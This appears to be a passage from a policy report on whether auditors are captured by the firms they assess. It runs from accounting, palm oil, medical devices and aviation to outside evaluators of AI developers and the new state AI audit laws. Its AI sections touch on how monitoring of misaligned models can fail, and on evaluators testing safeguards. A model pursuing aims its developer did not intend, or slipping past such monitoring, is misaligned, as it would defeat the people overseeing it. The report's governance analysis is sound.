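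Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, makes a respectable case that the levy works as a tax on public companies, so somebody has to watch how the PCAOB spends it, and only the SEC can. Atkins voted against the PCAOB's budget over salaries in 2007, so his position looks more like a settled conviction than a favor to auditors. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a charge of industry capture would need evidence that audit firms brought the changes about, and their liking the policy isn't enough. Elected governments are also entitled to change policy.

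The arrangement is still fragile because one agency, the SEC, now controls the PCAOB's appointments, dismissals, rules and budget. An industry that won over the SEC would also control the PCAOB, without having to influence its board directly. Guaranteed funding and protected terms would reduce that danger, but they would also make it harder to correct a board that failed without outside pressure.

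### A vote that palm oil growers' auditors survived

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) owns a label much like the FSC's. Growers, traders, retailers, banks and campaigners belong to it, and growers hire the bodies that certify them. In November 2018 its members adopted a resolution from Forest Peoples Programme to separate auditors from the companies they audit.

The resolution relied partly on reviews by ASI, the accreditation body, which had found that a large number of audits missed violations. It also addressed the possible objection that the office holding the money and picking the auditors could come under pressure or become corrupt. A panel would supervise the office, outside accountants would check it, and members would see which certification body got each job. The RSPO's staff and a task force had nine months to produce a plan.

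Two and a half years later there was no new system. The RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee Gap Analysis Workshop* (2021) records a work plan that included "exploring options" to separate auditors and clients "in some part". People at the meeting listed lack of independence among the likely reasons auditors missed labor abuses. One participant complained that auditors who ride through a plantation in the company's cars will not look independent to the people living there. A senior staff member wondered whether everyone was ready to abandon the model the RSPO had used since 2004.

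Growers sat on that committee, and it worked by consensus, so a proposal that had won a general vote could still stall there. But the minutes record no opposition to the change, and they describe the RSPO as chronically short of staff and money, which may explain much of the delay. The FSC's motion 61 similarly began as a demand for reform and became a study of the problem.

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that spent a decade evaluating multistakeholder bodies, thinks such disappointments are typical. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) draws on its work on 40 international bodies that set standards for companies, including the FSC and the RSPO. Only about one in eight gave people affected by the companies' conduct a place on its governing body. Monitoring methods were often too weak to detect abuses, and few victims could expect a remedy. MSI Integrity concluded that these bodies can build trust and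 help people learn, but that governments should not rely on them to protect human rights.

That verdict deserves weight because it comes from an organization that had set out to help such bodies improve. However, the review has better evidence about the bodies' design than about their results. It shows that many of them lacked basic safeguards and that good evidence of benefits was scarce. It doesn't compare plantations or factories in the schemes with similar ones outside them, so it can't show how much better or worse conditions would have been without the schemes.

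### Breast implants and European notified bodies

In the European Union, a manufacturer of risky medical devices needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organization that a national government has authorized to assess products. Most are private companies. The manufacturer pays the notified body it chooses, which can be in any member state.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV never examined the implants or the company's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud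 in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that it had done what the law required. This defense had some merit, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only once there was evidence that something might be wrong. PIP is therefore weak evidence that being paid by the company it assessed corrupted an auditor, since a government-paid assessor who announced visits and checked only the paperwork would also have missed the silicone.

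A sting by reporters provided better evidence about competition among certifiers. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how they invented a hip implant based on a type that had already harmed patients, took it to several certifiers, and found some willing to help it to market.

The EU has since tightened the rules without changing who pays. Under a 2017 regulation, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A manufacturer can no longer apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and experts from several countries jointly examine the notified bodies themselves. These measures directly address what went wrong with PIP. They also reduced the number of notified bodies, and the queues became so long that in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years.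 It is hard to tell whether patients are safer, because scrutiny of manufacturers, certifiers and governments increased at about the same time.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit, chose the members, and had them report to Boeing managers, while the FAA supervised the unit as a whole.

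Two crashes of the new Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had initially delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the transport department's inspector general.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House transportation committee, describes pressure on Boeing employees who held powers delegated by the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Some employees with these powers knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software activated wrongly, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. The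 committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

Delegation was only part of the failure. The committee found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so the company also had influence inside the agency. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training a new plane requires. That group's work was already done by government employees, so taking every approval back in-house would not have helped them if Boeing still gave them false information. Stein and colleagues place aviation among the industries where public bodies are most heavily involved in audits, and that was formally true of the 737 MAX too.

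Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each engineer Boeing picks for the unit, and managers who interfere with those engineers face penalties. In 2024 an expert panel reported that a reorganization at Boeing had made retaliation less likely but still possible. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these again, in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors and Boeing's own staff now certify similar planes from the same factories, which is close to a test of delegation. Comparing the defects each group finds would provide more useful evidence than most of the case histories here.

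### The bodies compared

The table lists these cases with the three main bodies. The last column rates only the strength of the evidence for the outcome next to it.

| Feature | Arrangements | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the overseer's money | Industry fees at the FSC, ICANN and FINRA; a compulsory levy, mostly on audited companies, at the PCAOB | Audit firms cannot starve the PCAOB, but the SEC can | Strong on who holds the power; weak on whether it changes decisions |
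| Choice of auditor | Auditees choose at the FSC and the RSPO, under EU device rules and in company audits; Boeing used its own staff | Serious failings went unreported in several cases; none of these bodies has switched to assigned auditors | Weak here; the Gujarat trial is much better evidence |
| Board majority | The NASD got a non-industry majority in 1996; accountants hold two of five PCAOB seats | Oversight improved around both changes | Weak; at the NASD some of the improvement came first |
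| Veto rights | Chambers at the FSC, two houses at ICANN, consensus in an RSPO committee | Industry votes blocked traceability at the FSC; separation of auditors stalled at the RSPO | Strong for the FSC votes; weak for the RSPO |
| Staff movement | PCAOB staff to KPMG; ICANN's chairman to a domain company | KPMG obtained inspection plans; at ICANN, a loss of trust | Strong for KPMG; weak on how long a cooling-off period should last |
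| Publication | PCAOB reports with a secret part; outside research on Nasdaq prices | Clients seem to have learned little from the reports; the research preceded reform at the NASD | Moderate |
| Outside authority able to overrule | The SEC over the NASD and the PCAOB; California's attorney general over ICANN; the FAA over Boeing | Forced or encouraged change after a scandal, but often missed the problem for years | Moderate; the pattern recurs in different industries |
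| Repeated inspection of auditors' work | The PCAOB | Better audits by several measures | Moderate to strong; no randomized trial |

Inspection has the best record of any measure in the table, but its value depends on other measures there. The KPMG case shows that loose rules on staff movement can defeat it, and the secrecy of the PCAOB's reports limits who can act on the inspectors' findings. An outside authority also needs information before it can use its power. Supervisory power alone was not enough for the SEC, which had overseen the NASD for decades, or for the FAA, which had an office dedicated to Boeing.

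Seven or eight bodies are too few to separate the effect of one feature from another, especially when a single law changes five features at once. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because these cases are famous for having gone wrong. Suppose 95 of every 100 certification bodies take money from their auditees, and failures occur at random. About 95% of the failures will then involve bodies paid by their auditees, even though the payments caused none of them. A fair test would need to include certifiers that never made the news, but hardly anyone writes their history.

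Scandal also distorts the "after" part of a before-and-after comparison. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a British government blog, observes that scandals have helped bring about structural change in sustainability certification. But a scandal also frightens auditors and makes their clients more vigilant, regardless of the new rules. Audits would probably have improved for a while after Enron even if Congress had done nothing. Comparing countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with countries that refused them helps with this problem, because auditors in both groups knew about Enron.

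## How AI companies' outside assessors work in practice

AI developers still largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). American audit firms, by contrast, cannot refuse an inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. When AI developers give assessors access to private records, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

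### Who does the work and who pays

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' safety claims. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to its website, but it has accepted free access to their models and free computing credits. This support gives companies less leverage than a fee would, since METR can't pay salaries with it. But a company can withdraw it, and only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

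The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also turns down money from the leading developers. It studies how audits should work and doesn't sell them, so it needs private access less than METR does. *Fortune* reported when AVERI launched in January 2026 that its donors included rank-and-file employees of AI companies, as well as AIUC, the startup that certifies AI agents. AIUC would gain business if audits became normal, so an organization can refuse developers' money and still have funders with a stake in the result.

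Other assessors accept payment. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that it offers to pay all of its outside testers, though some decline, and promised that no payment depends on the findings. That promise rules out the crudest incentive, a bonus for a good result, but testers still have an interest in getting the next contract, which was the larger sum in the earlier worked example.

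AI companies pay the accounting and certification firms that assess them, as is usual for audits. Schellman, for instance, issued the ISO 42001 certificate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025. That certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how Claude behaves.

Government institutes take no fees from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, though it still largely needs developers' agreement to test models before release. The US equivalent is a division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This doesn't prove that anyone softened a finding, but as at the PCAOB, an assessor may still have to please politicians even when companies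 can't cut off its funding.

### The September promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedding" outside evaluators, who would work inside it with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar offer. In response, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic and other companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

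Embedding evaluators in AI companies could make audits less dependent on what the companies tell auditors. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-step scale of how much confidence they justify. They put the best current practice on the lowest step, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and consider the top two steps not yet feasible. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question staff directly, which makes it harder for the company to control what the evaluator knows.

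Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is correct, and it is the main difference from banking, where the supervisor's powers come from law. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the bank regulator in Kwak's anecdote identified with the bank despite having legal powers.

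By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic was also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks.

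### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest current example of a leading AI company paying for its own assessment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether the models pursue the aims Anthropic intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

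Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) announced a commercial partnership in which the two companies formed a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, whoever paid for the report.

Anthropic's money would be a small part of Accenture's revenue, which was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, which the announcement doesn't promise, that would be $200 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue. This small share would count in Accenture's favor under DeAngelo's argument about large firms. But the careers of the people at Faculty who run the evaluation may depend on keeping Anthropic happy, and the consultants who install Claude for clients certainly have an interest in its reputation.

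Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet the financial requirement, judging by the share of its revenue that comes from Anthropic. Its operational independence is much more doubtful because it has a dedicated Claude practice, and Anthropic would be the one deciding whether its own supplier meets the standard.

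### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Yet until at least October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

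Anthropic and OpenAI both gave a different account, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

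METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website.

The companies have a good reason to want some control, because an evaluator who has watched a model in training knows things that a rival would pay for, and some details could help criminals. But the same facts often matter for judging risk, which leads to arguments and redactions, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings who spoke to Reuters. For example, if a safeguard fails, the description of how it failed is the evaluator's finding and also information the company has reason to keep secret.

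Two of the proposed protections would create new problems. One would have company staff observe the evaluators at work, which could make employees less candid in interviews. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would prevent them from carrying secrets between the companies, but it would also leave a specialist team with only one client. In the earlier worked example, evaluators were most tempted to be lenient in that position.

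The terms now differ a good deal between kinds of assessor.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors; developers have supplied free model access | Anthropic and METR agree | Anthropic | METR decides its conclusions; Anthropic may redact private information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled in public; Anthropic keeps a right of approval with new firms |
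| Accounting and certification firms | The auditee | The auditee | The auditee, within the standard's requirements | The certificate is usually public; the auditee usually decides who sees the full report |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Government, with the developer's agreement | Mostly the developer | Depends on the agreement |

### What METR could criticize

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's reviews of these reports are the best public evidence of how an outside assessor behaves when the developer controls access.

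Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report and prepared an updated review to match. It also published its original review, told readers to prefer the original, and included an appendix on how the two differed. Readers can therefore compare them, which is rarely possible with a commercial audit.

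In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and it gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

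Readers could not see all the evidence behind that judgment. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a sound reason to withhold them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But without METR's comment, the public would have had too favorable a picture of the monitoring, and outsiders still cannot check whether METR weighed the examples correctly.

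Under the contract for a third review, in November, Anthropic could redact any private information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

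This is a better arrangement than silence or a company veto. It resembles a qualified opinion on a company's accounts, where the auditor states what it could not verify. But it still depends on trust in METR and on Anthropic's willingness to keep granting access to a critic. So far Anthropic has done so, granting closer access in October after the harsh review of the February report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

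Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

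The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Either account could be true, and they partly overlap. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something without permission, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR, the policy at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who worked on other things.

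Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who isn't sure what they may share now has a strong reason to tell an outside evaluator less. A written rule that listed what staff may share with approved evaluators, and protected those who shared it, would also help the company by making real breaches easier to prove.

### When employers decide whether a law applies

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates to get a yearly bias audit from an outside auditor, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that tools must meet.

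The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. The city's rules define this narrowly: the tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor or override them. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a résumé can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and nobody has to approve that conclusion.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for an outsider's inability to tell a lawful absence of documents from an unlawful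 one.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Of all the evidence on AI assessment, this comes closest to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because it describes a rule that changed in the industry's favor under pressure from the industry. But 16 interviews can't establish how much of the narrowing was due to lobbying. City officials might also have wanted to avoid requiring audits of tools as simple as spreadsheets.

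The city's enforcement did little to correct the problem. The New York State Comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the consumer protection department received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. This was effectively a back-check on the regulator, and it shows that the first review missed a lot, but not why. The gap could be due to a lack of expertise as easily as to sympathy for employers.

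New York's experience also qualifies the lesson from Gujarat, where the law required plants to submit an audit. A legal duty creates little demand for honest audits if the company being audited decides whether the duty applies. An employer that dislikes a draft audit could even reclassify its tool as outside the law and publish nothing, which would have the same effect as hiding a bad credit rating.

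### A small and friendly profession

Few people can evaluate an advanced AI model, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. They also cite work from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees and warns of an intellectual "monoculture".

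METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for financial auditors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, both used to work at OpenAI.

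Having worked at an AI company can weaken or strengthen an evaluator's scrutiny. Former employees know where to look, and some left because they disagreed with the company. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). If those ties do bias evaluators, they would tend to make them too alarmed about extreme risks. The more convincing worry is that a like-minded group may overlook other harms. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans neglect everyday harms in hiring, health care or public services, though some of them work for organizations that evaluate AI and would gain from a wider remit.

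The shortage also limits the available remedies. Gujarat's lottery could draw on dozens of audit firms, but so few teams can review Anthropic or OpenAI that a lottery among them would often assign a former colleague of someone at the company. Long cooling-off periods would shrink the pool further, but Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions between auditors and AI companies. They also recommend public disclosure of financial relationships and standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. The many contributors to their proposal include people from METR, AIUC and the testing company UL Solutions, so some of the likely auditors helped write it.

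### How to find out whether assessors are captured

Assessors' dependence on AI developers is well documented. Developers choose most of their assessors, pay some of them, decide what they may see and can often remove details from their reports. None of this shows that an assessor has changed a conclusion to suit a developer, and METR's published criticism is evidence against the simplest version of that charge. That evidence is limited because it comes from one unusually independent organization and covers only reviews that a developer allowed to go ahead.

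A fair test of whether payment affects assessors' judgment would give two qualified teams the same stored model and internal records, with the developer paying one team and a third party paying the other. Honest teams would also disagree, since the methods are unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The test would therefore need a baseline from pairs of teams that were both paid by a third party. If those pairs differed on three findings in twenty, with no consistent direction, while developer-paid teams were milder than their counterparts on nine in twenty, that would be strong evidence that payment affects judgment.

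Records of redactions would also help, because an independent reader with access to the full text could check whether developers cut unfavorable findings more often than equally sensitive favorable ones. A complete history of which evaluators asked for access, received it and lost it would help as well. If teams that published criticism were much more likely to lose access than teams that didn't, the threat of losing access would be real even if nobody had ever put it in writing.

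Nobody has published such data. Carpenter and Moss would also ask for proof that the company meant to influence the result, and such proof is usually in private messages.

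## What AI laws and standards require of independent assessors

Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 on who may assess AI systems and on what terms. These laws prohibit some conflicts of interest, but they all let companies choose their own assessors.

### California's two laws

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems, but does not require AI companies to hire one. The governor signed it on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored it. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designation.

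Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment must not depend on the results. The IVO must also not depend on that company for its operations or management. The agency must consider these criteria when it decides who qualifies, so their strength depends on how the agency applies them.

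The working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency will consult consumer and labor groups only "as appropriate". Engineers know which tests are practical, and competing companies have some reason to object to a rule that favors one of them. But all the companies would gain from cheaper and milder assessments, and rivalry among companies at ICANN gave little protection when the organized groups agreed.

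A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This requirement therefore does not seem to cover audits for voluntary labels.

AB 1405 has more specific conflict rules than SB 813. Auditors may not evaluate anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. Individuals may not discuss employment with an auditee during the audit, and former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work they were materially responsible for. Reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a conflict.

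Legislators considered restricting the jobs auditors could take after an audit but dropped the rule. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, shows that earlier versions banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* analysis had proposed to "further restrict the revolving door". The final law bans job talks during the audit, which prevents an explicit bargain, but auditors can apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, so they can still be agreeable in the hope of an offer.

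AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, including the AICPA's code. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it must notify the state accountancy board, which investigates. Relying on the profession's rules spares accountants from following two overlapping sets, and the AICPA's code is detailed and well established. But the AICPA now has a stake in AI certification through its partnership with AIUC, and one of its sections refused to fund the independence reviews planned in 2000.

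The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" at a hearing, according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. The Chamber argued that without objective standards for judging auditors, a register would promote audits of questionable quality. Shea Brown, who heads the audit firm BABL AI, testified in favor of the bill, according to the firm. Both sides had a commercial interest, because the Chamber represents companies that might have to buy audits and Brown's firm sells them.

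The Chamber had a point, since the final law requires auditors to follow widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Still, a register lets the public see who the auditors are and gives people somewhere to report misconduct.

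### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a voluntary pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own measures and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Fathom, an organization that promotes IVOs, described the pilot somewhat inaccurately as testing AI products against safety standards set by the state.

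This lets the state use expertise it may lack. It could also let IVOs compete for clients by setting easier standards as well as by auditing leniently. A company could compare five definitions of acceptable risk and pick the weakest. The department can prevent this only if it knows enough to recognize a weak definition.

Applicants must submit a policy for avoiding conflicts of interest, but the act does not specify what the policy must contain or who pays the IVO.

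The act is stricter about failure. The state may revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO's program was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the program. In the earlier worked example, this would raise the penalty for leniency, because the IVO could lose all its clients in the pilot at once. The threat works only if harm occurs and someone traces it to the model. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it starts, so it may have few failures to learn from.

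### What a certificate is worth in court

In Connecticut, a company sued by a private party over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model can use its verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within the scope the state approved. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also can't use the verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

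California's SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Benefits like these give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but they also make a certificate more valuable to companies that don't deserve one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would lose $500,000 in sales if its auditor refused a certificate, and that starting again with a new auditor would cost $1 million. The developer has no reason to switch. But if it also faces a $100 million lawsuit, and the certificate would reduce its chance of losing from 50% to 45%, the certificate is worth another $5 million. Looking for a more lenient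 auditor then makes financial sense, so an honest auditor is more likely to lose the client. Capital rules created a similar demand for high bond ratings.

Lawsuits can also expose bad audits, because an injured person's lawyers can demand the auditor's files and question its staff, which an ordinary customer can't do. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years. The limited benefits that passed therefore seem safer than the presumption California dropped, which would have given companies more reason to want a lenient certificate and made it harder for injured people to win.

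### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois is the first state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but the audits start in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires an audit of whether a developer complies with the law. Compliance includes publishing and following a safety framework that the developer writes, so the auditor will partly be checking the developer against its own rules. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's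 summary of the bill. The law names no authority to approve auditors.

This resembles Gujarat's system before the trial, although AI developers attract far more public attention than textile plants, which may discourage the crudest false reports. The legal duty is still an advantage over the voluntary schemes in California and Connecticut, because a developer can't escape a strict auditor by giving up audits altogether. If Illinois later wanted to assign auditors, developers would have to accept them.

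Neither of the two proposals in Congress is law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed through the Commerce Department. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would also set up twice-yearly audits by licensed IVOs and would override some state AI laws, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

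The Great American AI Act draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. Some protection is sensible because few firms would audit a powerful AI model if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but this protection would also cover careless auditors. It would reduce the penalty for a bad audit just as the law made audits more common. A cap on damages could keep auditors in the market while still holding them liable for carelessness.

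The consequences of a bad finding also matter. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic suggested to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. In Gujarat, accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced severe punishment. If most bad findings about AI had no consequences, developers could tolerate strict auditors and ignore what they reported.

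Other states are moving more slowly. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the state revoke an IVO's license if its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. Few other bills, laws or standards address obsolete methods, though AI tests become outdated quickly.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that asks them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check those controls. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to oversee the findings and the response.

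Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, objects that the accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

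Both critics work for firms that sell audits, and rules on qualifications would probably favor established firms like theirs. Their request fits Stigler's account of industries seeking regulation that keeps out new competitors. The criticism can still be right, because a promise of independent review means little if each company decides what "independent" means, and auditors who do careful work lose business to cheaper rivals.

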